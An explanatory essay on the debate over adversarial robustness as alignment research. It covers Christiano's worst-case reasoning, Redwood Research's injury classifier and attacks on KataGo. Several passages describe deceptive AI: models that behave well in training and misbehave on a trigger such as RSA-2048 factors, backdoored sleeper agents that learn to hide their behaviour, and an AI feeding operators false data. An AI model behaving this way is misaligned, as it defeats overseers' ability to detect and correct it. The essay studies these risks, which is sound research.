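# The debate over adversarial robustness as AI alignment research

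## Why Christiano made worst-case performance an alignment problem

Adversarial robustness research tries to make machine-learning models behave acceptably even on inputs chosen to make them fail. AI alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that try to do what people want. Since about 2018, alignment researchers, writing mostly on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, have disagreed over how much robustness work helps alignment. Some doubt that anyone can make models robust. Others doubt that robust models would lower the risk from AI systems with aims of their own, or suspect that the work mainly makes AI more capable. Much of the argument goes back to a post of 1 February 2018 by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, who argued that alignment might fail altogether unless someone learned to control how badly a model can behave on any input it might meet.

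### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a model fail. In the standard illustration, an image classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After someone adds a faint pattern that a human would hardly notice, the classifier labels the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

The main defence is adversarial training: search for inputs on which the model fails, train the model on them, and repeat. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L measures how bad the model's output is on an input x with correct answer y. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the worst loss small over a set A(x) of inputs that the adversary may put in place of x:

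min_θ E [ max_{x′ ∈ A(x)} L(θ, x′, y) ]

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization trains the model against it. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with a search. A weak search makes the model look safer than it is.

Much academic work restricts A(x) to inputs within a small distance of x. The correct answer is then already known, because a panda with slightly altered pixels is still a panda. An unrestricted adversary may use any input, so somebody has to look at each new one and decide whether the model got it wrong. In 2018, Google researchers announced a contest that allowed unrestricted attacks. A classifier only had to tell birds from bicycles, and attackers could submit any image whose label a team of human judges unanimously agreed on. The contest was to run until a defence survived 90 days without a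 confident mistake.

Christiano's argument concerns this wider kind of failure, which an input can trigger even if no attacker supplied it.

### When a single failure cannot be undone

A powerful system that fails catastrophically may quickly do irreversible damage. Christiano concluded that such a system must perform well on average on the training data and also never fail too badly when the data change or a very rare case occurs. He thought the difficulty of achieving this was one of the most likely reasons that "prosaic" alignment, meaning aligning systems built with roughly today's methods, might be impossible. He wrote that failing to solve this problem "seriously calls into question the feasibility of aligned ML".

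A small calculation in Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), the product of research at OpenAI with Christiano as mentor, puts numbers on the worry. Suppose a model behaves acceptably at each step with some fixed but unknown probability, that every value of this probability is equally likely beforehand, and that the model has behaved acceptably on all n steps of training. The chance that it misbehaves at least once in m steps of deployment is then

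m / (m + n + 1)

After a million clean training steps, the risk is about one in a thousand over a thousand steps of use, and about one half over a million. Hubinger considers the starting assumption conservative, so real models might do better. But the calculation also assumes that deployment looks exactly like training, which understates the risk.

The concern also appeared outside the alignment forums. DeepMind (2019) gave a similar reason for building adversaries to test reinforcement-learning agents before release, arguing that even very small failure probabilities are unacceptable when one mistake can have large consequences.

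"Worst case" here means the worst input. Christiano also uses the phrase to mean the worst possible facts about how neural networks learn and generalise. In *My research methodology*, he looks for training methods that would avoid egregious misalignment however those empirical facts turn out.

### Malign failures, and who is to recognise them

Christiano wants to avoid malign failures in the worst case, not every error. He calls a failure benign when a system meets a novel situation, does not know how to handle it, and performs poorly. Its behaviour may be erratic, or it may serve an outside attacker. He compares such failures to security vulnerabilities. Like human incompetence, they can be disastrous in a high-stakes setting, but they do not systematically push the world away from what humans value, and he thinks it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate them in the worst case. In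 a malign failure, the system keeps behaving competently but applies its intelligence to an unintended goal. That is an existential risk even without any other dangerous technology. Christiano thought malign failures were less likely than benign ones and might be avoidable even in the worst case, and he says his optimism depends on trying to rule out only the malign ones.

By this definition, classifying an altered image of a panda as a gibbon is a benign failure, and so are many of the failures an ordinary attacker could cause. Christiano's argument for worst-case research therefore does not support most of the academic field's work in 2018, even where the methods overlap.

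The two kinds of failure can be hard to separate. Christiano's example is a system that predicts a human's preferences and then searches over all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is even slightly off, the search may settle on a strategy that exploits the error, and the system then competently pursues the wrong thing because of an honest mistake. He hoped to make the distinction clearer by aiming for corrigible behaviour, which leaves people able to correct the system, instead of optimal behaviour, but he called this hope highly speculative. *AI Alignment 2018–2019 Review*, a survey of the field, contains a similar argument: humans are not robust to arbitrary mistakes either, so the aim should be to ensure that, even in the worst case, an agent keeps trying to leave people in control.

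Training against malign failures requires someone who can recognise them. Christiano therefore wanted an overseer significantly smarter than the model in training. He hoped to get one through "amplification", in which, for example, a human answers hard questions with the help of many calls to the model. The goal would then be to find a model that never produces an output the overseer would diagnose as catastrophically bad. He suspected that earlier safety researchers had despaired of reliability partly because they pictured a model much smarter than its overseer. His approach depends on a working form of amplification, because without one nobody could tell which of the adversary's finds are malign failures.

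### Low stakes and high stakes

In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano separated the worst-case problem more clearly from the rest of alignment. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. This requires that AI systems cannot corrupt their training or seize resources faster than people can collect new data and retrain them. Under that assumption, nobody has to anticipate tricky inputs. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it and the total harm stays small.

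Christiano states the goal formally. Let ρ be the most utility that one decision can lose, k the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. A low-stakes solution should come within O(ρk√T) of the utility that an aligned model would achieve. Since the loss grows with the square root of T, a system that runs a hundred times as long loses about ten times as much in total and a tenth as much per decision. Standard theory proves such a bound only for convex losses. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and he offers heuristic reasons to expect the bound to hold for them. The bound is also informative only when ρk is small compared with everything at stake, which is not the case if one decision can destroy the whole value of the future.

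Christiano calls the other half of the problem "handling catastrophes", and he concedes that he does not quite know how to formulate it. He began with the low-stakes half partly because he expected a good training objective to resemble the specification that adversarial training or verification would need. He also thought low-stakes settings could be dangerous, because if humans cannot understand what AI systems are doing, the situation can deteriorate through many small failures. Daniel Ziegler credited Christiano with this breakdown of alignment in *Training for Very High Reliability* (2022), an episode of the podcast AXRP. Ziegler worked on Redwood Research's classifier project, the first large test of the worst-case idea.

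### Adversarial training as a search for catastrophe

Christiano's 2018 post lists three routes to worst-case guarantees: adversarial training, verification and transparency. In adversarial training, researchers train an adversary to search for inputs that cause catastrophe, then train the model on the inputs it finds. They hope that when the adversary can't find any more, none remain.

A search for failures may always leave some unfound. Christiano supposes that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A day has 86,400 seconds, which is enough to reach about the sixteenth failure. A search a thousand times as long, nearly three years, reaches the twenty-sixth. Since 2^10 is 1,024, searching a thousand times as long adds only about ten failures, however many have already been found.

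Suppose the search in this example encounters situations at the same rate as the deployed system, so that failure N comes up about once in 2^N seconds. After T seconds of searching and fixing, the remaining failures occur at a combined rate of roughly one in T seconds. That is excellent average performance. But if many copies of the system then run for a combined 1,000T seconds, they will encounter about a thousand failures, of about ten new kinds. Christiano says that nature is many times more complex than any training procedure and will expose failures that the procedure cannot.

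Christiano's answer is to make failures easier for the adversary to produce than they would be to encounter in ordinary use. The adversary might use interpretability tools, which partly reveal a network's internal workings, to guide its search. It might succeed just by getting the model to "think" in a way that could lead to catastrophe under other conditions. Designers might simplify the system's inputs so that realistic ones are easier to fake, or use amplification to make the adversary more powerful. Christiano also suggests letting the adversary set some of the model's internal computation directly, but warns that an adversary with too much control can make any model fail, which would make the failures uninformative. He also mentions that training might take very long or never converge, but considers this less likely to be fatal.

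### Verification and the missing specification

*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), a post on the blog cleverhans, distinguishes verification from testing. Testing a system means running it in several conditions and watching for defects, while verifying it means producing a compelling argument that it will not misbehave under a very broad range of circumstances. Christiano's version of verification is a certificate that the system does not behave badly on any input.

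Such certificates are very hard to obtain for any network that computes something interesting. Christiano does not think this is hopeless if designers can train the model to be easy to verify and ask only for an easy property that it satisfies with room to spare. The worse problem is that nobody can write "never do anything catastrophic" as a mathematical statement to verify.

He proposes some ways around this, but considers none of them satisfactory alone. One is to build a slow but reliable model of the overseer and verify a fast model against it. The slow model's speed matters less because it never has to run in deployment, but the verification depends on its being right. Amplification might help with that. If people trust a model of the simple process from which amplification starts, verification could extend that trust one step at a time. The starting model would still need its own guarantee,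 perhaps for a narrow range of questions or a weaker model.

Another proposal does not require an explicit specification. An attack needs only one bad input, but ruling out attacks directly means listing every input and showing that each is harmless, and that list is exponentially long. A proof system shortens it by giving the adversary extra moves, including "attacks" that correspond to no real input. If this stronger adversary cannot win, no real attack can succeed. The approach would need a catastrophe-checker that can judge the fictitious attacks as well as the real ones, and Christiano leaves open what a certificate that no attack succeeds would amount to.

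### Transparency

People can look inside a model while training it. Christiano illustrates the benefit with aliens who simulate human evolution to produce mathematicians. If the aliens only watched from outside, they might conclude that humans faithfully solve whatever problem they receive. If the aliens could read the humans' minds, they might find that the humans work only because they believe they will die otherwise, and would behave very differently as soon as they had a chance to escape.

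Christiano thinks transparency is much better suited to malign failures than to benign ones. His reason is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, makes a part of the network intelligent only by exercising it on training data. A malign failure requires intelligence, so it must involve parts of the network that were already active in training. Researchers can look for it there without having to imagine the future situation in which it would appear. He warns that this reasoning is extremely subtle and easy to get wrong.

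It is also risky to correct each discovered failure with new training data, though that is the natural step. Over many rounds, this might remove the failures that people can understand and leave those they cannot. Christiano wrote that unless developers had great faith in their tools, they would do better to treat the discovery of a potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

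### Could anyone know that the search was complete?

When the Alignment Forum republished the post, one commenter granted that each route would eliminate some failures but saw no strong argument that any would eliminate them all. An adversary with enough extra information might find every failure, the commenter thought, but nobody could know that it had. The lack of a specification seemed to rule out verification, and checking a model against a resource-intensive stand-in for human judgement would take orders of magnitude more queries than training it. Transparency tools could add safety, but probably nobody could guarantee that they showed every failure in a form people would understand.

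Christiano replied that a slower specification should only somewhat increase the computation needed for verification. He said the number of queries need not grow drastically if the property is easy to satisfy and the task uses nearly all of the model's capacity. The commenter agreed that the amount of computation was then not a clear obstacle. The commenter had also thought the case for transparency assumed that AI systems generalise badly beyond their training data. Christiano denied this and said he was claiming only that the intelligent parts of a model must do something during training, whatever they do later. The commenter accepted this too.

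No one answered the complaint about adversarial training, and Christiano's own 2^N example supports it. More searching lowers the expected number of failures, but no amount of searching can show that every failure has been found.

### Inputs that no adversary can construct

Some failures cannot be found by any search of this kind, however long it runs. A deceptively aligned model, which behaves well in training in order to pursue other aims later, needs some sign that training is over. Hubinger takes an example from Christiano, a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had managed to factor. The factors can be checked with one multiplication, but no adversary in training could produce them, and someone might well publish them years later, when the model is in use. Any condition that is easier to check than to fake will work,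 and a future date may be enough. Hubinger's other example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is even harder for the adversary. RSA-2048 certainly has factors, so an adversary could at least show that a triggering input exists, whereas in 2019 nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis had a proof.

Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training as the answer to this problem, and Hubinger worked out the details. The adversary describes an input instead of producing it, for instance "an input that contains a factorisation of RSA-2048", and the overseer judges what the model would do on an input that fits the description. Hubinger, following Christiano, calls the description a pseudo-input. Christiano's 2018 list includes a similar relaxation, in which the adversary directly controls the model's internal computation. The adversary would put the network into the state that the factors would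 have caused, without having the factors.

Christiano set two conditions for pseudo-inputs. The adversary must be able to easily find a pseudo-input on which the model misbehaves, if one exists, and never misbehaving on any pseudo-input must still be easy enough for the model. Looser descriptions make the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. In the extreme case, no model could pass on "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone", because the description itself specifies the misbehavior.

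By 2019 Christiano had revised his argument, and the version Hubinger took up aims for "acceptable" behaviour, which includes honest mistakes and doing nothing interesting. Acceptability must be defined so that a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward is good enough, and so that requiring it does not make a hard problem much harder. One critic of pairing average-case and worst-case guarantees in this way doubted that avoiding catastrophe can be separated from the rest of a large task. Many small decisions that rest on the same faulty reasoning can go wrong together, without any one of them looking like the catastrophe.

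Hubinger's refinement was to weigh each description by how likely it is to come true. For a pseudo-input α, the penalty on the model is

P(α occurs in deployment) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given α)

where an amplified version of the model estimates both probabilities. If the factors of RSA-2048 have a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning up and the model would almost certainly misbehave on seeing them, the penalty is about 0.001, and training can push against it although nobody has seen such an input.

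The overseer must estimate the second probability from the model's internals, because it cannot run the model on an input it cannot build. Hubinger therefore makes transparency the core problem. An overseer can easily stay uncertain about any model it does not understand, but there must also be some competitive model, not too hard to find, that it can confidently clear. One commenter worried that training against the overseer's verdict might only teach a model to look acceptable. Hubinger agreed that this was a main concern but replied that the verdict has to hold up only until a model becomes deceptive. Before then, nothing is trying to fool the overseer, and the danger is ordinary overfitting, which Hubinger thought solvable. This reply works only if oversight takes effect before the model becomes deceptive.

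Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano later founded, have since developed the probabilistic side of the idea further. The center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* grants that a sufficiently advanced deceptive model might keep up its deception through extensive adversarial training. But such a model would probably still be wrong occasionally about whether it was in training. These mistakes might be far too rare for an adversary to find, but they would give the model a higher probability of catastrophe than an honest one, and a good enough estimate of that probability could distinguish the two models. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes building an estimator that itself withstands adversarial pressure and training the model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small.

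## Redwood Research's attempt to build a classifier that never fails

In August 2021 Redwood Research, a new nonprofit, began testing Christiano's idea. Its researchers wanted a language model that continues short passages of fiction without ever describing an injury. Christiano had proposed the project and sat on Redwood's board, and he disclosed both roles when he publicly explained why he was excited about it.

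Christiano saw the project as practice for testing dangerously capable models. A company could run such a model on many simulated situations in which it might seize power, and see whether it tries. He wanted AI companies to have large, experienced teams doing this before it became urgent. The injury task had a similar structure, because it should be extremely easy for a model, but ordinary training still leaves rare errors.

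Ideally the classifier would miss no injuries. Failing that, Christiano wanted 10 to 30 "nines" of reliability, where ten nines means one failure in ten billion. He was willing to accept many false alarms to get there. He conceded that the analogy was imperfect, since a model that writes an injury into a story is making a mistake, not waiting for a chance to do harm. He thought this and the project's other limitations reduced its value by roughly a factor of two, not a hundred.

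Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer, wrote in *Redwood Research's current project* (2021) that he did not count a missed injury as a failure if the story generator had not understood it either. In his example, priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the story continues: "A few did. And they were successful." Smaller language models carried on as though nothing had happened to Fil, while the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, got it right. But Shlegeris did not know how to define the failures a model should have been able to avoid, and Redwood counted every missed injury as a failure in its eventual paper.

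### The generator, the classifier and the attacks

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the system. A 2.7-billion-parameter generator, which the team fine-tuned on fan fiction, takes three sentences of a story and generates a fourth. A 304-million-parameter classifier estimates the probability that the new sentence introduces or worsens an injury. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system discards the sentence and generates another. Injuries included anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, as well as illness and death. No program could judge this reliably, so paid contractors labelled the data.

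A classifier could catch every injury by rejecting everything, so the team also had to protect the quality of the stories. Contractors compared filtered completions with unfiltered ones, and a 50% preference rate for the filtered ones would mean no loss of quality. The team chose the lowest threshold that kept the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for this rate above 48%. The system therefore accepted a sentence only if the classifier put the chance of injury below about 0.2%, and it rejected more than half of the generator's proposals. Such caution does little harm to fiction, because a story can continue in many acceptable ways. Ziegler told Filan, the host of AXRP, that a task with fewer good answers would probably allow less caution.

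The team attacked the classifier in three rounds and trained it on the results of each. First, contractors wrote passages in which someone was injured, watching the classifier's score and submitting a passage once its score fell below 5%. Next, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and contractors labelled the paraphrases that still got past the classifier. Finally, contractors edited passages that already contained an injury, using a tool that highlighted the words that influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

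For the final comparison, the team trained four classifiers on 166,210 passages each, replacing some ordinary passages with adversarial ones at every step:

| Training data | Adversarial passages added | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Estimated rate of injuries after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages only | 0 | 2 | 0.003% |
| + hand-written attacks | 1,492 | 3 | 0.005% |
| + paraphrases | 12,514 | 2 | 0.003% |
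| + tool-assisted attacks | 4,904 | 2 | 0.002% |

### Results on ordinary text

The missed injuries come from a test on 100,033 new passages, about 2.4% of them injurious. Filtering with the first classifier, which had no adversarial training, cut that rate to an estimated 0.003%. The estimate for the last classifier was 0.002%, but both confidence intervals include zero and they largely overlap. These estimates appear in an earlier version of the paper. In the main text of the final NeurIPS version, Ziegler and colleagues give only the counts and conclude that adversarial training did not affect performance on ordinary text.

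In its estimates, the team weighted each prompt by 1/a, where a is the share of the prompt's completions that the classifier accepts. The system draws completions until the classifier accepts one, so prompts that often lead to injuries need many draws, and each draw is another chance to miss an injury. A prompt with a = 0.05 needs about 20 draws and counts 20 times as much as one whose completions all pass. A few such prompts can change the result a lot, and the team warned that its error bars were probably too narrow.

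A larger test would have separated the classifiers better, but no feasible test could have confirmed Christiano's ten nines. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each sample. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent samples is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n samples falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. Seeing no failures in n samples therefore gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 100,000 samples that bound is 0.003%, so even a perfect classifier could not have shown a much better result than Redwood's first one. Demonstrating ten nines of reliability would take 30 billion samples without a failure. Redwood put the cost of labelling 30,000 passages at about $10,000, and at that price 30 billion would cost about $10 billion.

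Ziegler and colleagues suggested trying techniques similar to AMLS, a statistical method that approaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If an event requires nine stages, and each has a one-in-ten chance once the previous one has happened, the event has a one-in-a-billion chance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a variant to estimate the probability of language model outputs that rare. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep sampling from the original model but repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare event. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the worst queries in a small test, and their forecasts hold for up to a thousand times as many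 queries. All these methods need rare failures to resemble more common ones or to give some sign that they are near, and the failures of a model that behaves perfectly until it sees the factors of RSA-2048 might do neither.

### Results against attackers

Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find an injury that the first classifier missed, and 26 minutes to find one that the last classifier missed. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44 minutes. The last classifier also caught most of the examples that contractors had built to fool earlier classifiers, and the examples built to fool the last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Adversarial training had apparently removed some weaknesses without adding many new ones.

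Ziegler said the two kinds of test loosely match two strategies a deceptively aligned model could use. It might misbehave at random, but so rarely that training would probably not reveal it, which is why the failure rate on ordinary text matters. Or it might wait for a striking change in its inputs, the kind of change an attacker tries to create.

When Redwood announced its results, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, questioned whether the project had worked. He had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough that a person without tools could not find a failure. Instead, the effort needed to find one had only doubled, and he expected a first doubling to be much easier to achieve than later ones. Ziegler replied that the classifier was quite robust compared with normal machine-learning models, and guessed that an unaided person would need at least several hours to find a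 clear failure. He agreed that the team had made more progress on offence than defence. The tool seemed to speed up attacks about tenfold, and 4,900 tool-assisted examples were not many for such a small model to learn from.

The tenfold figure came from an informal trial with one contractor, who found an example every 20 minutes with the tool but only one in three and a half hours without it. Redwood had also advertised tool-assisted attacks as about 1,000 times more efficient than random sampling, and another commenter objected that the fair comparison was with attackers who had no tool. When Redwood made that comparison, the tool's advantage shrank to less than twofold. In the same experiment, contractors without the tool took 44 minutes to find an example that fooled the last classifier, well short of the several hours Ziegler had guessed. This does not quite refute his guess, because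 he meant clear failures and the contractors mostly found borderline ones.

### Redwood's retrospective

In September 2022 Redwood published a much harsher assessment. The team regretted the positive tone of its announcement and wrote that it had fallen well short of its goal, a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. Random sampling still found failures. After finishing the paper, a team member spent around 40 minutes using the tool to construct a completion in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, well below the threshold.

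The classifier had also learned little from the adversarial data. When the team raised the threshold from a conservative 0.2% to an ordinary 50%, the classifier labelled more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted examples harmless, although contractors had judged most of them injurious. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier detecting signs of the contractors' edits. That would explain why it rejected more of these passages at the 0.2% threshold but still scored nearly all of them as probably safe.

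Redwood blamed some of this on how it had collected the data. Many contractors found simple tactics and reused them, and the team updated the model only once while the contractors were using the tool. With frequent retraining, those tactics would soon have stopped working and the contractors would have had to find new ones. Redwood had also told them to push the score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious. This encouraged borderline cases, so the classifier never trained on failures as obvious as the exploding eyes.

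The choice of task caused a more basic problem, because the classifier could miss an injury simply by misunderstanding the story. Redwood called such mistakes failures of capability, not alignment, since even an aligned model would make them. A much bigger classifier would have scored better, but the team thought it would have learned little about alignment from building one. One reader found that GPT-3 did identify the exploding eyes when asked to go through the text step by step. Redwood answered that this was unsurprising, since the team had built the example against a different model, and that the relevant test was how easily someone could find failures in GPT-3 by attacking it directly.

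### Catastrophes that require competence

Redwood proposed to work instead on tasks in which only a capable model can cause a catastrophe. The catastrophes it feared most, such as an AI hacking its own data centre and feeding the operators false data, take great skill and do not happen by accident. The team could have made the fiction task more like this by counting only vividly described injuries and training the generator itself instead of a separate classifier. A weak model would then almost never fail. A model that did fail would have to know something about how to describe an injury, so it should also be able to learn to avoid describing one. Ziegler also wanted to add a safety margin by defining catastrophe narrowly for testing but training the model to avoid a wider range of behaviour. Redwood had tested its classifier on the wide definition, which included ambiguous cases.

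A core reason for the team's optimism about alignment was that a model with the right incentives should find it easy to avoid a competent catastrophe, because it only has to refrain from causing one. One reader asked what the right incentives would be, which matters because a deceptively aligned model would also refrain, but only during training.

Redwood thought its own poor choices might explain the weak results, so it did not claim a negative result about adversarial training. It concluded only that nobody should expect to achieve robustness in hard settings while making many mistakes. It then moved to simpler tasks in which a program could recognise the failures. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised on that work, later wrote that the team made slower progress than it wanted over several months and stopped. The simpler tasks did not involve expensive human labelling or a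 vague definition of injury, so those two difficulties cannot fully explain the slow progress.

### Was the failure predictable?

In 2023 a group of anonymous critics wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the failure was "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds or thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend models against adversarial examples. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best defence still got fewer than half the images right after barely perceptible changes. Redwood had taken on the harder problem of defending against an unrestricted adversary, and the critics thought a better literature review and advice from specialists could have saved much time and money.

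Steinhardt answered that people can call any ambitious project's failure obvious in hindsight. He thought Redwood had picked a good problem but executed the project badly. It had combined two hard goals, an unrestricted adversary and a definition of failure that only humans could apply, when it mainly cared about the adversary. He agreed that Redwood had lost time because it didn't know the literature well, including a few weeks on a problem that researchers already knew in another form. The critics replied that they did not object to the choice of problem either.

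Others doubted the comparison with images. One commenter pointed to earlier projects, at Meta and elsewhere, in which people wrote text to fool language classifiers. A Redwood researcher reported fooling Meta's sentiment classifier by hand in about ten minutes but needing the tool to fool Redwood's. Another commenter recalled that Redwood had originally meant to eliminate only failures on text the model understood, which might be feasible even if full robustness is not. This answers the charge that the original aim was hopeless, but the paper did not measure that narrower kind of robustness.

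In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt around the middle of 2025, Shlegeris says the project went "kind of surprisingly badly". By then the AI company Anthropic had built its "constitutional classifiers", which block dangerous requests to language models, and had also tested them against human attackers. Shlegeris had asked Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher, whether Redwood's paper had helped, and learned that it had had little influence. He says the first announcement took the tone it did because Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff and he felt pressure to project strength, which he now regrets. He wishes the team had started with a one-month project that would have been fine to do badly.

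### Models with something to hide

Redwood's classifier did not conceal its behaviour, so it could not show what adversarial training does to a model that does. In the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when they saw a particular trigger. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), adversarial training then taught the models to hide this behaviour better instead of removing it. The researchers had deliberately trained the models to deceive, so the experiment tested whether deception can survive training, not whether ordinary training produces it.

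Latent adversarial training tries to get around the need to find the trigger. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits a model into a first part f, which turns a text x into internal activations, and a second part g, which turns those activations into an output. The attacker leaves the text alone and adds a small disturbance δ to the activations:

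min_θ Σ L(g_θ(f_θ(x) + δ), y)

In the targeted version, the attacker chooses δ to push the model towards a harmful answer, and training then adjusts θ so that the model still gives the harmless answer y. This implements Christiano's suggestion of letting the adversary set some of the internal computation, with a limit on the size of δ so that the adversary does not get too much control. But the method needs examples of harmful answers, so someone must already know roughly what the hidden behaviour is.

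*AuditBench* (2026) used adversarial training to make hidden behaviour harder to find. Its researchers planted behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to create test cases for people who audit models. At first the models often mentioned their planted behaviours in reply to unrelated prompts. After adversarial training against these disclosures, they did so far less often, even on prompts that the training had not covered, but they still showed the behaviours. Training that explicitly penalised disclosures worked better than training on good examples alone. The researchers concealed the behaviours on purpose, but a developer who penalised every visible sign of a problem could do the same by accident.

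## FAR.AI's Go attacks and the argument that alignment methods rest on exploitable models

Redwood's classifier was too small to show whether a much more capable system would have similar weaknesses. Many people expected more capable systems to be more robust. Researchers at MIT, the University of California, Berkeley and FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit founded in 2022, tested this expectation on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

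### Why Go was a hard case

KataGo plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest that many other systems were vulnerable too. Go is a contest, so a program that plays well on average should also do well against an opponent looking for its weaknesses. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and idealised versions of this training provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. It also searches through possible continuations before each move, which gives it a chance to catch its neural network's mistakes, and the attacker can only make legal moves.

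The team trained an adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters. Whenever the adversary began to win reliably, the team gave it a stronger version of KataGo to play.

The first adversary used 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into ending the game early, when the scoring rules for computer Go favoured the adversary. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) recall that some Go players doubted this was a real exploit, since two humans would have agreed that KataGo had won. The team blocked the trick with a hard-coded rule, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

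Training a new adversary against the patched program produced the "cyclic" attack. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Training the adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. It won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search. It also won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps ("visits") per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans.

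More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of games at a million visits and 72% at ten million, a setting that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The team played only 50 games at each setting, so the true win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

The adversary loses to human amateurs. Yet without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A member of the team pointed out that a human who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would rank among the best 250. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

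David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the error comes from how the network counts a group's "liberties", the empty points next to its stones. A group survives as long as it has at least one. KataGo's convolutional network passes information only between nearby points, so it may count liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works for a group that branches like a tree. In a ring, the totals can travel round and count the same liberties again, which makes the group look safer than it is. Wu estimated that large rings matter in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, so training did little to favor a better method. Breaking the ring removed the error in many of the positions that KataGo misjudged.

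### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions that had practised such positions for much longer. They also tried two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they trained a new program from scratch, using a vision transformer, which is less tied to local patterns than KataGo's convolutional network.

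| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Cyclic, final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
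| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Cyclic, same adversary trained further | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rules then forbid it to recapture. Training this adversary took 6% as much compute as training the defender, and the separately trained adversary in the table took less than 5%.

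The original adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, also beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Convolutional networks therefore cannot be the only cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays against copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

The defences did make KataGo harder to attack. After nine rounds, it lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had trained against, and the separately trained adversary had little success against deeper search. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack. But most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring, which a novice can learn to handle from a short explanation. KataGo had learned the examples but not the general rule. Wu told Scientific American, in *Can AI Be Superhuman?*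 (2024), that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

### From an incompetent helper to a misaligned system

Misjudging a ring of stones looks like incompetence, or what Christiano calls a benign failure. FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (March 2023) addresses two objections: that a system with such gaps in its understanding seems unlikely to threaten humanity, and that a specialised Go program may reveal little about general systems.

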